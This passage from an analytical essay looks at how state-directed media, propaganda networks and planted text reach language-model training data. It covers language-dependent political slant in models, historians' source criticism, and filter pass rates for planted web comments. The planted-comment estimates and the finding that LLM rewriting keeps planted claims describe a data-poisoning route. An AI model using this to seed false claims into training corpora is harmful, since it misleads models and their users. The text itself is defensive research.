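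The differences between the three copies are more informative than the 80% figure. General Chinese web text also made answers more favorable, so part of the shift doesn't depend on scripted articles. Scripted news had a larger effect than newspaper articles on similar subjects, which is the paper's best evidence that state direction itself matters. But the articles were only roughly matched by subject. One category was as broad as "business and finance", so some differences in subject probably remained.

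The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. Documents used late in training tend to have more influence, and here the scripted articles came last, with nothing else mixed in. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiment as a plausible mechanism. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. However, the effect weakened when they translated the instruction-tuning data into Chinese, and commercial assistants presumably receive some instruction tuning in Chinese.

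### The same question in Chinese and English

In the Llama experiment, scripted news affected answers most in Chinese and less in languages that share fewer characters with Chinese. If commercial models learned from similar text, they should also be more favorable to China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same political question, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt. The team translated the answers so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each prompt had used. The assistants picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favorable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance.

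An automated version used 828 prompts about six countries, with a language model as the judge. On questions about China, the judge rated the Chinese-prompted answer more favorable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were 72.6% and 84.0%. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese.

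The fifth study found the same pattern using 822 real prompts from ChatGPT users and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The team estimates that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language chats in its source concerned Chinese politics. In about half of those chats, users asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, which could carry the slant to other readers.

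Companies have since retired these models, so the team repeated the studies on newer ones and published the results on a companion site. The site's *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A panel of six models judged the answers, and all nine models were more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese. Unlike the original paper, the replication left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

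This kind of test can show only a small gap between languages when a model is equally slanted in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese model whose Chinese answer won only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers already praised China's political system. *Cross-Model Audit* addresses this by comparing different models within the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both Chinese and English.

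Messing's finding that newer models complete more of the state phrases comes from this replication. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The scoring software looked for a match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer had more chances to match. These changes may account for some of the increase, but they can't explain why the same models completed state phrases more often than ordinary web phrases, since both kinds went through the same procedure.

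### The comparison of 37 countries

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so one government's media policy can affect much of the text in that language. The team gave two GPT and two Claude models about 134 prompts per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

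The less free a country's press, the more that asking models questions in the country's own language tended to shift their answers in its government's favor. In the countries with the freest press, using the local language made little difference or made the answers slightly less favorable. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship in newer models.

This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues tested several alternative explanations. If some languages produced warmer answers about everything, the pattern should also appear in questions about the United States and China. It mostly didn't, although the languages of less free countries did produce somewhat warmer answers about China. Using Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the point of comparison gave similar patterns for every model except Claude Sonnet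 with Chinese. Other measures of media freedom also gave similar results.

These checks don't rule out some other explanations. Languages such as Turkmen and Tajik have little text on the web, and developers probably do less instruction tuning in them. The Llama experiment suggests that less tuning could explain some of the slant, because instruction tuning in the same language reduced it. Waight and colleagues accept that companies could close the gap between languages with enough fine-tuning, but argue that this would hide a symptom of the influence without removing the influence itself.

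National pride is another possible explanation, since people may write approvingly about their own country without being told to. The team responds that censorship removes critical writing, so even ordinary web text from a controlled country reflects state policy. That is probably true of China, but it makes the theory hard to test because there is no uncensored mainland Chinese web to compare with. Training another copy of Llama on text from Taiwan would provide a partial comparison.

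### Favorable answers and false beliefs

Even if the team is right about the cause, a favorable tone doesn't show that a model has learned false facts about events. Most of the prompts asked for an evaluation, such as whether a leader had done more good than harm, and the judges chose the answer that was more favorable to its subject. A model could praise Xi Jinping more warmly in Chinese and still give the same accurate account of a missile strike in both languages.

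Some of the answers do make factual claims. Whether China is an autocracy is partly a matter of definition, but "China is a democratic country" contradicts what the same model said before the extra training. Still, the team tested only what the model asserted, which doesn't show that the model believes it in the full sense. Experiments that train models on specific false claims are a more direct test.

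State control could still affect what a model learns about a war, mainly by keeping information from being published. Suppose Port Maren's government owned every newspaper in the local language and let them report only that the missile had missed its target. Each article would be accurate, but a model that learned from them would have no local account of the damage. Stewart adds that models "separate the message from the messenger". Readers of a state newspaper can see who published it, but a chatbot's answer may not show them its source.

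### A Russian-oriented model that rejected Russian claims

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) found that adapting a model to Russian made it less sympathetic to Russian claims about Ukraine, the opposite of what we would expect if a language carried its government's views into a model. They compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had adapted, two for Ukrainian and one for Russian. The prompts covered ten disputes, including whether Ukraine has a Nazi regime and whether Russian forces committed atrocities in Bucha. For each dispute, the model had to divide 100% between the documented account and the Russian narrative. The table gives the average share for the documented account when the prompt was in Russian and asked for a detailed analysis.

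| Model | Adapted for | Average for the documented account |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | No particular language | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Lapa favored the Russian narrative on six of the ten questions. On the supposed Nazi regime, it gave the documented account 30%, while Saiga gave it 95%. The two models listed similar facts, but Saiga labeled the Russian arguments propaganda and Lapa treated them as a legitimate side of a historical debate. Lapa's scores also depended on the language of the prompt, averaging 9.5 points below the four-model mean in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian.

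Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's developers used mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's Russian text probably included political journalism and rebuttals of propaganda. They inferred this rather than finding it in the training text. MamayLM's score also shows that adapting a model to Ukrainian doesn't have to weaken it, so the surprising result for Ukrainian models comes only from Lapa.

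The percentages are also an unreliable measure of what a model has learned. In one Russian answer, Gemma rated the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation as much stronger but gave that position 35%. When the researchers asked the same question in a conversational style, the figure was 75%. On the annexation of Crimea, all four models gave the documented account 75%. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the large body of legal writing on the subject, but two of the models gave word-for-word identical answers, which could also mean that the adaptation barely changed them.

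The result doesn't contradict the *Nature* paper. Russian isn't one of the 37 languages the paper covers, and many people outside the Russian government's control write in Russian. In the Llama experiment, too, the kind of Chinese text made a difference. But the result counts against treating a text's language as a guide to its slant. This matters to developers who filter Russian-language data, such as those of the European model TildeOpen.

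### State media in 114 languages

Better tests need to separate a text's language from the government behind it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for this, WorldStateMedia, which contains 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries and 114 languages. The researchers took the articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets that draw on Common Crawl, and labeled each outlet as editorially independent or controlled.

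They report that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The recent jump came mainly from independent outlets blocking web crawlers. Over the same period, state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Multiplying the two shares for each year shows that controlled outlets grew much less as a share of all English pages, from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

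The label "controlled" covers Russian state outlets, Al Jazeera and, since a reclassification in 2025, Voice of America, so it doesn't mean that an outlet's news is false or that the outlet is hostile to the West. With the 2022 ratings, which predate that reclassification, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

State media make up a much larger share of pages in some smaller languages, with 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The datasets and methods both differ. Li and colleagues count only pages on the outlets' own sites, which leaves out the copied passages that made up most of the matches in CulturaX.

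Two sides of a war can publish very different amounts of news. In the dataset's sample of articles from state-controlled outlets, 215,984 articles in English came from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. The Russian articles described Crimea as having "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian ones described it as annexed by Russia.

Li and colleagues then gave four models articles from the dataset as search results for 720 questions about disputed territories. Articles from a country's state media moved the models' answers toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. Agreement with Wikipedia, the study's standard of accuracy, fell in 8 of 16 test conditions and rose in 2. Searching Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 conditions, as expected given that Wikipedia was also the standard. The models date from 2024, and the experiment tested retrieval, not training.

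The same articles could support a training experiment that the *Nature* paper lacks. About 60% of the state-media pages in Belarusian come from controlled outlets. Researchers could train one copy of a model on those pages and another on the independent ones, then ask both the same questions in Belarusian. Language couldn't explain any difference in their answers. The researchers would also have to sort the outlets by government, because the controlled group may include American-funded broadcasters that criticize the government in Minsk.

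## The case for using the methods of historians and archivists

Sorting news pages by the government behind them, as the Belarusian experiment would require, is a small part of what historians call source criticism. They have long used this method to judge whether a source is authentic and whether to believe its statements. Archivists have related methods for storing records so that later readers can still make those judgments. The case for borrowing from both fields is that a training set holds billions of statements but very little of the information a historian would need to assess them.

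### Who made it, and could they have known?

The German historian Ernst Bernheim set out the method in a handbook in 1889. *Introduction to the Study of History*, by the French historians Langlois and Seignobos (1898), divides source criticism into external and internal criticism.

External criticism establishes who made a document, when, where and in what form. The document's own label is only a starting point, because any competent forger supplies one. The forger Vrain-Lucas offered the French scholar Chasles letters signed with the names of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were real. Historians therefore compare the label with the handwriting, the language, the standard phrases of the office that supposedly issued the document, and the events it mentions. For example, a poem in an eleventh-century manuscript can't be by Saint Bonaventure, who was born in 1221.

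The same reasoning can date an undated text. Its author wrote it after the latest event it mentions and probably before the next major event it omits. Suppose text extraction removed the date from the Port Maren article. If the article describes the strike but not the official denial two days later, its author probably wrote it in those two days.

Internal criticism asks whether the author of a document could have known what it states and whether he had a reason to mislead. Langlois and Seignobos list the usual reasons, which include practical gain, loyalty to a group, vanity, a wish to please the public, and official rules that push a clerk to record everything as normal. The historian looks for the interest the author thought he had, which may seem strange to us. King Charles IX of France, for example, falsely boasted of having organized the St. Bartholomew's Day massacre. The Social Design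 Agency's boasts about its reach may be similar.

Distance from the event matters too. Someone who saw the burning building in Port Maren had a chance to find out what it was, while a blogger abroad knows only what their source knew, so any detail the blog post adds is probably invented.

Langlois and Seignobos warn readers against two mistakes that data filters also make. The first is trusting a confident tone and precise detail, which show only the author's imagination or nerve. Olmo's quality classifier also scores text by its form. The second mistake is sorting whole documents into good and bad and accepting everything in the good ones. Even a false story needs a true setting, so the fabricated Port Maren article may give the right street and the hospital's real name. An honest newspaper may also copy the false death toll. Historians therefore judge each statement separately, which a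 filter that keeps or drops whole pages can't do.

### A hundred copies, one witness

The rule most relevant to training data is that Langlois and Seignobos count an observation once, even if a hundred authors repeat it. In the earlier example, the 60 "hospital" passages might all go back to one anonymous post, and the 40 "warehouse" passages to four reporters who visited the site separately. A historian would then have four witnesses for the warehouse and one for the hospital, but the model would still assign a higher probability to the hospital.

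Historians recognize copies by their mistakes. People who copy a correct text independently won't all make the same errors in the same places, so shared errors point to a shared source. With enough manuscripts, a scholar can draw a family tree of the copies, called a *stemma codicum*, and set aside every copy whose source survives. Identical reports of an event also suggest a shared source, because two witnesses won't describe it identically. Three Port Maren residents who disagree about the hour and the number of explosions but all describe a warehouse by the railway are better evidence than thirty pages that all report forty dead and give the same details in the same order.

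Accounts by different authors aren't always independent. People who share an interest or work under the same pressure can agree on a falsehood without copying one another, so newspapers that follow one government's script shouldn't count as separate sources. Langlois and Seignobos treat agreement as inconclusive until the historian has shown that the accounts are independent.

Removing duplicates from a training set does part of a historian's work, but the Olmo developers kept the latest copy, and a historian would want the earliest. Copies are also evidence, because scholars compare them to reconstruct a lost original. Nobody can do that for a news story if the dataset has no record of the deleted pages.

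Rewritten copies are harder to catch than exact ones. Comparing details instead of wording would help, because a language model told to rephrase the Port Maren story will usually keep its false death toll. Langlois and Seignobos thought plagiarists nearly always give themselves away, but they wrote long before anyone could produce a thousand versions of a story in an afternoon, each with a different death toll and eyewitness.

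### Genuine records that lie and forgeries that tell the truth

Archivists use a discipline called diplomatics to study how official documents are created, what form they take and how they reach us. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, traces the discipline's origins to a weakness in ancient law, which treated a document as authentic if it came from a temple, a public office or an archive. People therefore took forgeries to those places to give them authority. A false claim gains credibility in much the same way today when someone gets it into Wikipedia.

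In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck, a Jesuit scholar, published principles for testing old parchments. He applied them to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I and wrongly declared it a forgery, which discredited many genuine charters at the monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk who had lived there, replied in 1681 with a treatise comparing the ink, script, language, formulas and seals of about two hundred documents. Diplomatics as a science dates from that treatise, which was partly a defense of genuine documents against a test applied with too much confidence.

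Duranti's *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995) distinguishes two qualities that are often confused in ordinary speech. A record is authentic if it is what it claims to be and nobody has tampered with it. It is reliable if it can stand for the fact it describes. Reliability depends on how people made the record, especially whether it is complete and how closely rules controlled its creation. Putting an electronic seal or time stamp on an unreliable message proves only that the message hasn't changed since. Cryptographic provenance likewise can't establish that a photograph is reliable.

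Each quality can exist without the other. Duranti gives the example of a certificate that contains false information even though the proper office issued it in the proper form. The Russian Ministry of Defense really did claim to have captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, so if GDI is right that the capture never happened, that claim is a modern example.

Forgeries can also be accurate. When fire or war destroyed medieval charters, owners sometimes wrote replacements with counterfeit seals and signatures to prove rights they really had. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) reports a similar case. Attacks on the airport on October 8, 2026, destroyed a Saudia airliner, but the video of a missile blowing it apart was fake, and the real photographs show only the aftermath. A filter that removed every page with the fake video and accepted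 every authentic document would discard true reports that the plane was destroyed and keep the claim that Volnoye was captured.

Historians and archivists don't fully agree about how official procedure affects the reliability of records. Duranti holds that stricter rules produce more reliable records. Langlois and Seignobos think strict rules also tempt officials to falsify small details, such as a meeting's date or who attended. Scripted state news is a harder case for Duranti's view, because its editors follow tight procedures meant to control the message. Duranti can answer that reliability also requires a writer with a duty to be accurate or an interest in being so. But she developed her account for records that people make in practical business, and most web pages aren't of that kind.

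### Keeping records together

Archivists also protect information that no single document contains, such as chain of custody, the record of who has held an item, when, and what they did with it. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court's technical protocol requires this history in chronological order, along with the identities of the source and the original author.

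Two further rules grew out of French and Dutch archival practice in the nineteenth century. *Respect des fonds* means keeping one creator's records together and separate from anyone else's. Original order means keeping those records in the arrangement their creator used. If someone leaks a single page of the Port Maren hospital's register, listing forty deaths, the page is hard to assess alone. If the archive still has the whole register in order, along with the ambulance log from the same week, a researcher can check whether the page is consistent with them.

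A compilation of war clips shows what happens without these rules. Posts in 2026 presented its eight short clips as US strikes on Iran. *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran'* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traced most of them. One clip showed an Israeli strike in Lebanon, and another showed a tower collapsing in Gaza in 2023. The last two appeared to be fake, and Full Fact couldn't place the sixth. The first three had circulated since March with a caption that called them "render footage" of a possible scenario. Later posts dropped that caption and presented the clips as real attacks on Israel or Russia, though they still had a "RENDER FOOTAGE" watermark in the corner.

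When developers assemble a training set, they similarly separate web pages from the sites they came from, combine them with pages from millions of other sites, and usually shuffle the result.

### The Berkeley Protocol

Human rights investigators have adapted these methods to online footage. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* is a guide for people who collect online evidence of war crimes and other abuses. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) issued an advance version in 2020 and the full edition in 2022.

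The guidance starts with collection. If an item might be used in court, the investigator should save at least its web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the full page. A longer list adds the media files, their metadata, relevant comments, the collector's name and a hash value. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Investigators then keep one copy untouched and work on another.

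To verify an item, investigators analyze its source, the file and its content, and compare the results. Source analysis covers who posted the item, whether that person's other posts suggest they were in the country, who funds them, and how soon after the event they wrote. In technical analysis, investigators look for editing and read any metadata the platform hasn't removed. Content analysis includes matching buildings to maps, using shadows to estimate the time of day, and checking for circular reporting, in which several outlets repeat a claim from one source and seem to confirm it. OHCHR recommends the phrase "first copy found online" over "first copy online", because someone may have deleted an earlier copy or shared it privately.

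In the protocol's chapter on preservation, authenticity means only that an item hasn't changed since an investigator collected it, so an archive can hold an authentic copy of a miscaptioned video.

### A market fire in Ajman

A video that circulated in March 2026 illustrates how these methods work. It was filmed from a moving vehicle and shows a burning building under a large cloud of black smoke. Posts on X and Facebook said the building was Dubai's international airport. The claim was plausible because, as Alphonso (2026) reports in *Old UAE Fire Video Falsely Linked to Dubai Airport Drone Attack*, a drone had hit a fuel tank near the airport on March 16, starting a large fire and halting flights.

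A historian would first split the caption into separate claims: that the video shows the airport, that it shows that week's fire, and that an attack caused the fire.

The next step is to look for earlier copies. For *Israel-US-Iran conflict–Dubai airport on fire?*, NewsMeter searched for still frames from the video and found no exact match. It found reports of a similar-looking fire in 2020 at a market in Ajman, another city in the United Arab Emirates, but didn't accept the resemblance as proof. A keyword search then turned up a closely matching YouTube video from August 6, 2020. Full Fact traced the clip to a Facebook post from the same month, whose Nepali caption described a massive fire in "Ajman, Dubai".

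The upload date alone refutes the claim about that week's fire. A video that was online in 2020 can't show a fire in 2026, just as an eleventh-century manuscript can't contain the work of someone born in 1221. But an early date doesn't make the Nepali caption correct, and the caption was wrong on one point, since the market is about 50 kilometers from Dubai.

The fact-checkers needed other accounts of the fire to establish what the video does show. Alphonso cites a BBC report that it began at 6:30 p.m. on August 5, 2020, in Ajman's new industrial area, and a post by the broadcaster CGTN America with six views of it. The Quint's *Old Video of Fire in Ajman Market* adds a report from the UAE newspaper Gulf News with an image of the same location. The written reports could all rest on one statement from the emergency services. Footage from different positions is stronger evidence, because copying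 one video can't produce a second camera angle. The fact-checks aren't independent evidence of the fire, since they draw on an overlapping set of posts and reports from August 2020.

The corrections didn't stop people from using the video. Full Fact's *Video shows 2020 market fire in UAE* records posts from June that presented it as energy infrastructure in Tel Aviv after an Iranian attack. In October, posts presented it as a strike on an Israeli oil facility, which led to a third correction, Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026). A clip of a 2015 warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, has been reused more widely. Full Fact saw it presented as Ukraine in 2022 and as Tel Aviv in 2024, and its *Old clip of warehouse explosion in China* covers a version that places it in the Iranian city of Bushehr. Langlois and Seignobos had noticed that vivid stories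 are also easy to move from one country or time to another.

In a text-only training set, the Dubai caption would appear without the video. The caption alone is fairly close to the truth, because there was a large fire near the airport that week, but pairing it with the Ajman video makes it badly misleading.

### What training data leaves out

Each step in that check used evidence from outside the caption, such as an upload date, an older copy or a second camera. Much of this evidence is lost when developers extract the text and remove duplicates. Some datasets keep web addresses, which is how Li and colleagues could find state media in FineWeb. But the addresses are stored separately from the text, so the model never sees them unless the developer adds them.

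The table matches the historian's questions to information that a training set could keep.

| Historian's question | What a training set could keep |
|---|---|
| Who published this? | Web address, named author, owner of the site |
| When? | Publication date, date of first capture, date of last edit |
| In what form? | Original page code; whether the text was an article, a comment or an advertisement |
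| Is it an original or a copy? | Links to matching pages, with the earliest one marked |
| How did the author know? | Named sources, outgoing links, place of writing |
| Why might the author mislead? | Funding, state control, role in the conflict |
| What was it part of? | Links to the author's other pages; pictures together with their captions |
| Has anyone altered it? | Hash of the original, log of each processing step |
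| Has anyone corrected it? | Links to corrections and fact-checks |

Some of these fields would be easy to fill in. A crawler already has the address, the time of capture and the page code, and software finds matching pages when it removes duplicates. It takes research to establish how an author knew something and why the author might mislead.

Baillie's *Plausibly Historical?* describes a format for recording how an author knows something. Databases often store facts as triples, such as "missile, struck, hospital," which leave out who made the claim. A structured assertion record adds the speaker and the basis, as in "X says that the missile struck the hospital, based on Y," where Y can be another such record. A chain of these records could trace thirty Port Maren articles back to one anonymous post. Historians fill in these records slowly by hand, and Baillie, who works at the Austrian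 Academy of Sciences, thinks language models could help. But writers often leave it unclear which statement a reference supports, and they sometimes cite a work to dispute it, as most of the Community Notes that linked to Pravda sites did. There is also no agreed benchmark for the task.

Keeping this information would improve a model only if a developer used it, for example by filtering pages, weighting them differently or adding source labels to the text. The argument that this would help rests so far on an analogy with historians, but a historian who doubts a document can look for another one.

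### The archivists' own objection

Archivists have spent decades questioning whether provenance provides neutral evidence about the past. Verne Harris, writing about the government archives of apartheid South Africa, called what survives an "archival sliver". Officials destroyed some records on purpose and lost others through carelessness, and archivists then kept only part of the rest. The groups with the least power often appear in such archives only in other people's descriptions, or not at all.

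A strict provenance rule could carry the same imbalance into training data. Suppose a ministry issues a signed and dated statement that forty people died at the Port Maren hospital, while a nurse posts anonymously that the hospital is undamaged. The nurse is telling the truth and has good reason to hide her name. A developer who accepts only pages with a named author and a known institution would keep the ministry's statement and drop hers. In countries where the government controls the press, this rule could strengthen the institutional influence that Waight and colleagues describe.

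Critics also doubt that a document has a single creator. The archival scholar Tom Nesmith gives the example of a fur trader's journal from 1802–03, written on birchbark. Its provenance includes the trader, his employer, the Aboriginal practice of writing on bark, the family that kept the journal and the editors who later published it. A Pravda article may likewise have a Russian source, translation software, a site operator and a funder, and a field for one author would omit most of them. Another complaint is that AI projects such as the Data Provenance Initiative concentrate on who holds the rights to a text, which helps with licensing but is little help in judging whether the text is true.

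Some gaps in the data are deliberate, because many independent news outlets block crawlers and people delete their own posts. A developer shouldn't treat every gap as a fault to repair.

These are good reasons not to use provenance to decide which sources to include. They don't weaken the rule about copies, which doesn't depend on an author's standing. A thousand reprints of the ministry's statement still count as one source. The reasons also don't change the fact that the Ajman video was online in 2020.

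The nurse's post still has some value under these methods. Langlois and Seignobos reject a document if its author, place and date are all unknown, but her post has a date and names a place. OHCHR advises that not knowing the author generally isn't critical, because investigators can authenticate an item in other ways. If she included a photograph of the building, someone could match it to a map and compare it with later images.

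The criticism should still affect how developers fill in the table. An empty author field should mean "unknown," not "unreliable." Langlois and Seignobos made this distinction when they separated statements of unknown value from suspect ones. Entries on motive will involve political judgments, so a dataset should also record who made those judgments and on what evidence.

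## How much fabricated content survives crawling and filtering

How much source criticism could improve a training set depends on how much false material the set contains. Nobody outside the large AI companies can measure that directly, but research on public crawls and open models gives a rough idea.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

For its April 2026 audit, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network's main English-language site. The whole archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site had been publishing since 2023, so most of the increase probably came from the crawler visiting more often. Even so, the site added pages much faster than Common Crawl archived them.

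The forty thousand Pravda pages are a very small share of Common Crawl's archive. According to Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), that month's crawl alone contained 2.29 billion pages. If all the Pravda pages had been in that one crawl, they would have made up about 17 of every million pages. The real share is lower because Common Crawl collected them over many months.

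DFRLab calls the number "paltry" by comparison, but still expects it to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A small number could have that effect because, on a story that only Pravda sites published, their articles may be almost all the text there is. For Port Maren, the relevant figure would be the share of pages about that night, but the audit doesn't give such a figure for any event.

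In FineWeb, which its developers had already filtered, Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from openly state-run Russian outlets, about 200 times the Pravda count. The total covers crawls from 2013 to 2025 and can count the same article more than once. State media pages aren't necessarily false, but their presence in FineWeb shows that ordinary quality filters don't keep such outlets out.

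Counting propaganda by site name can greatly overstate how much there is. *The Digital Poisoners*, a blog post by Brandizzi, describes a search of 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains supposedly linked to the network. The search excluded English and still found almost 2 million matches for 2024. But two-thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have ordinary news outlets with "Pravda" in their names, which the list probably included. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the matching documents as hardcore propaganda.

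The same post reports that the domains were more common in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from Nvidia, than in the low-quality part (30 documents per million compared with 2). Brandizzi takes this as a sign that filters miss subtle propaganda. But if most of the matches came from real newspapers, their high quality rating was correct.

### What Llama could recite

DFRLab ran its recitation tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base because instruction tuning can hide what a model has memorized, and few base models of that size are public.

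Llama's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, eleven months before Common Crawl had even 37 articles from the English Pravda site. The network published most of its material after the cutoff, so a failed completion wouldn't show whether Pravda text gets through developers' filters. DFRLab acknowledges this, but also writes that training data "has already been compromised", and the evidence for that comes from other publishers.

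The clearest case is the RT article on "biolabs", which Common Crawl archived at least 17 times. Llama could reproduce that article but nothing from the nearly 10,000 archived pages of Reliable Russian News, the Doppelgänger site. Repetition may explain the difference, since a model is more likely to memorize an article that appears many times in its training data than one that appears once. Meta's filters may also have removed the site.

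Removing duplicates doesn't necessarily reduce 17 captures to one. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that several crawls captured can appear several times. Li and colleagues calculate that removing duplicates across their whole collection would shrink its 118 million state media articles to 58 million. Meta has its own process for removing duplicates, which may be stricter.

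Llama couldn't reproduce any of the news articles from Glassbridge, the pro-China network, which depend on JavaScript and so reached Common Crawl empty. But the same sites also carry paid press releases that don't need JavaScript. Llama reproduced one of these almost verbatim, an announcement by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN of a documentary about the Iraq War. It also recalled the phone numbers of companies named in other releases. (Press releases often appear on many sites, so Llama may have learned them elsewhere.)

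Newer models would allow a better test. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, lists cutoffs of July 2024 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, March 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and June 2025 for GPT-5.4, some of them inferred from release dates. DeepSeek's cutoff would be too early, but the other two fall within the period when Common Crawl was archiving thousands of Pravda pages.

Google and OpenAI don't release the base versions of those models. But Waight and colleagues got commercial GPT and Claude models to complete phrases from Chinese state media, so the same method might work for Pravda. The main difficulty is that the network mostly republishes other people's articles. A model could have learned a phrase from the original article, so researchers would need to test wording that appears only in the network's own translations.

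### The odds for a planted comment

A false claim can also reach a crawler through the comment section of someone else's website. In July 2026 Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted this way would get into a corpus that used Olmo 3's filters. They replaced comments in stored copies of crawled pages with test text, and planted nothing on live sites.

Their estimate multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the page has passed the stage before:

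$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{has comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{passes filters})$$

$$= 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first number is the 3.4% of pages that had comments in a sample of 181,857 from a December 2025 crawl. Text extraction kept the test comment 71.9% of the time. The last number is the product of three filters' pass rates, $0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471$. The table follows a million crawled pages through the whole process.

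| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the corpus, but nobody has measured how many actually do. For pages with comments, the chance of one getting through is about 4%.

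The filters score whole pages, so a false comment on a good page can pass with the rest of the page. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with the test text. Graf and colleagues don't consider this difference significant. In another of their simulations, a comment stating that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed every filter.

The 0.13% is a rough estimate. It assumes that a stranger could post on every page with visible comments, but in a related count, only 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. Using that share would lower the estimate to 0.03%. The English filter also removes foreign-language pages that the developer of a multilingual model would want. Without that filter, the estimate would be about 0.33%, if the quality classifier passed the same share of pages.

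Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with the 0.067% of documents in Olmo 3's corpus that come from Wikipedia, the main focus of earlier research on planted text. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure is a share of crawled pages, while the second is a share of the documents left after filtering. If pages with comments passed the filters as often as other pages, those whose comments survived extraction would make up about 2.4% of the crawled documents in the finished corpus. But the test comments averaged 37.5 words, so they would add far less text than the same number of Wikipedia articles.

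Fabricated content did not enter the archived pages through advertising. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on those pages, mainly because advertisements, like Glassbridge's articles, load through scripts.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do this in the style of Wikipedia, planted claims survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. The claims were that one company or product was better than another, so the rate for a false war report could differ. Rewriting may also remove the clumsy wording that would make a careful reader suspicious.

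The estimate doesn't apply to a false article on its own website, like the one about Port Maren, and there is no comparable public estimate for such articles. An article like this doesn't need a comment section, but a developer can block the whole site once someone identifies it.

### Reliable outlets that turn crawlers away

The balance between true and false reports in a crawl also depends on which publishers allow crawlers. Websites can ask crawlers to stay out through a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay out, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The rate for reputable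 sites was 23% in September 2023.

Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites refused Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. Suppose 100 sites of each kind cover Port Maren, and 45 reputable sites and five misinformation sites refuse the crawler. Misinformation sites would make up 63% of the sites captured, even though they are only 50% of the sites covering Port Maren.

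Some reliable reporting enters Common Crawl's archive against its publishers' wishes. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarizes a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, which found millions of paywalled articles in the archive. Older crawls also still contain articles from many outlets that have since blocked the crawler, but they contain nothing about new events.

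### First reports and late corrections

Even when an outlet allows crawlers, its correction may appear too late for a given crawl. Common Crawl describes each monthly crawl as a sample of the web, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives a median duration of 13.1 days across 71 crawls. The November 2025 crawl ran from the 6th to the 19th. If the false Port Maren article appeared on the 10th and a correction on the 25th, that crawl could capture the false article but not the correction.

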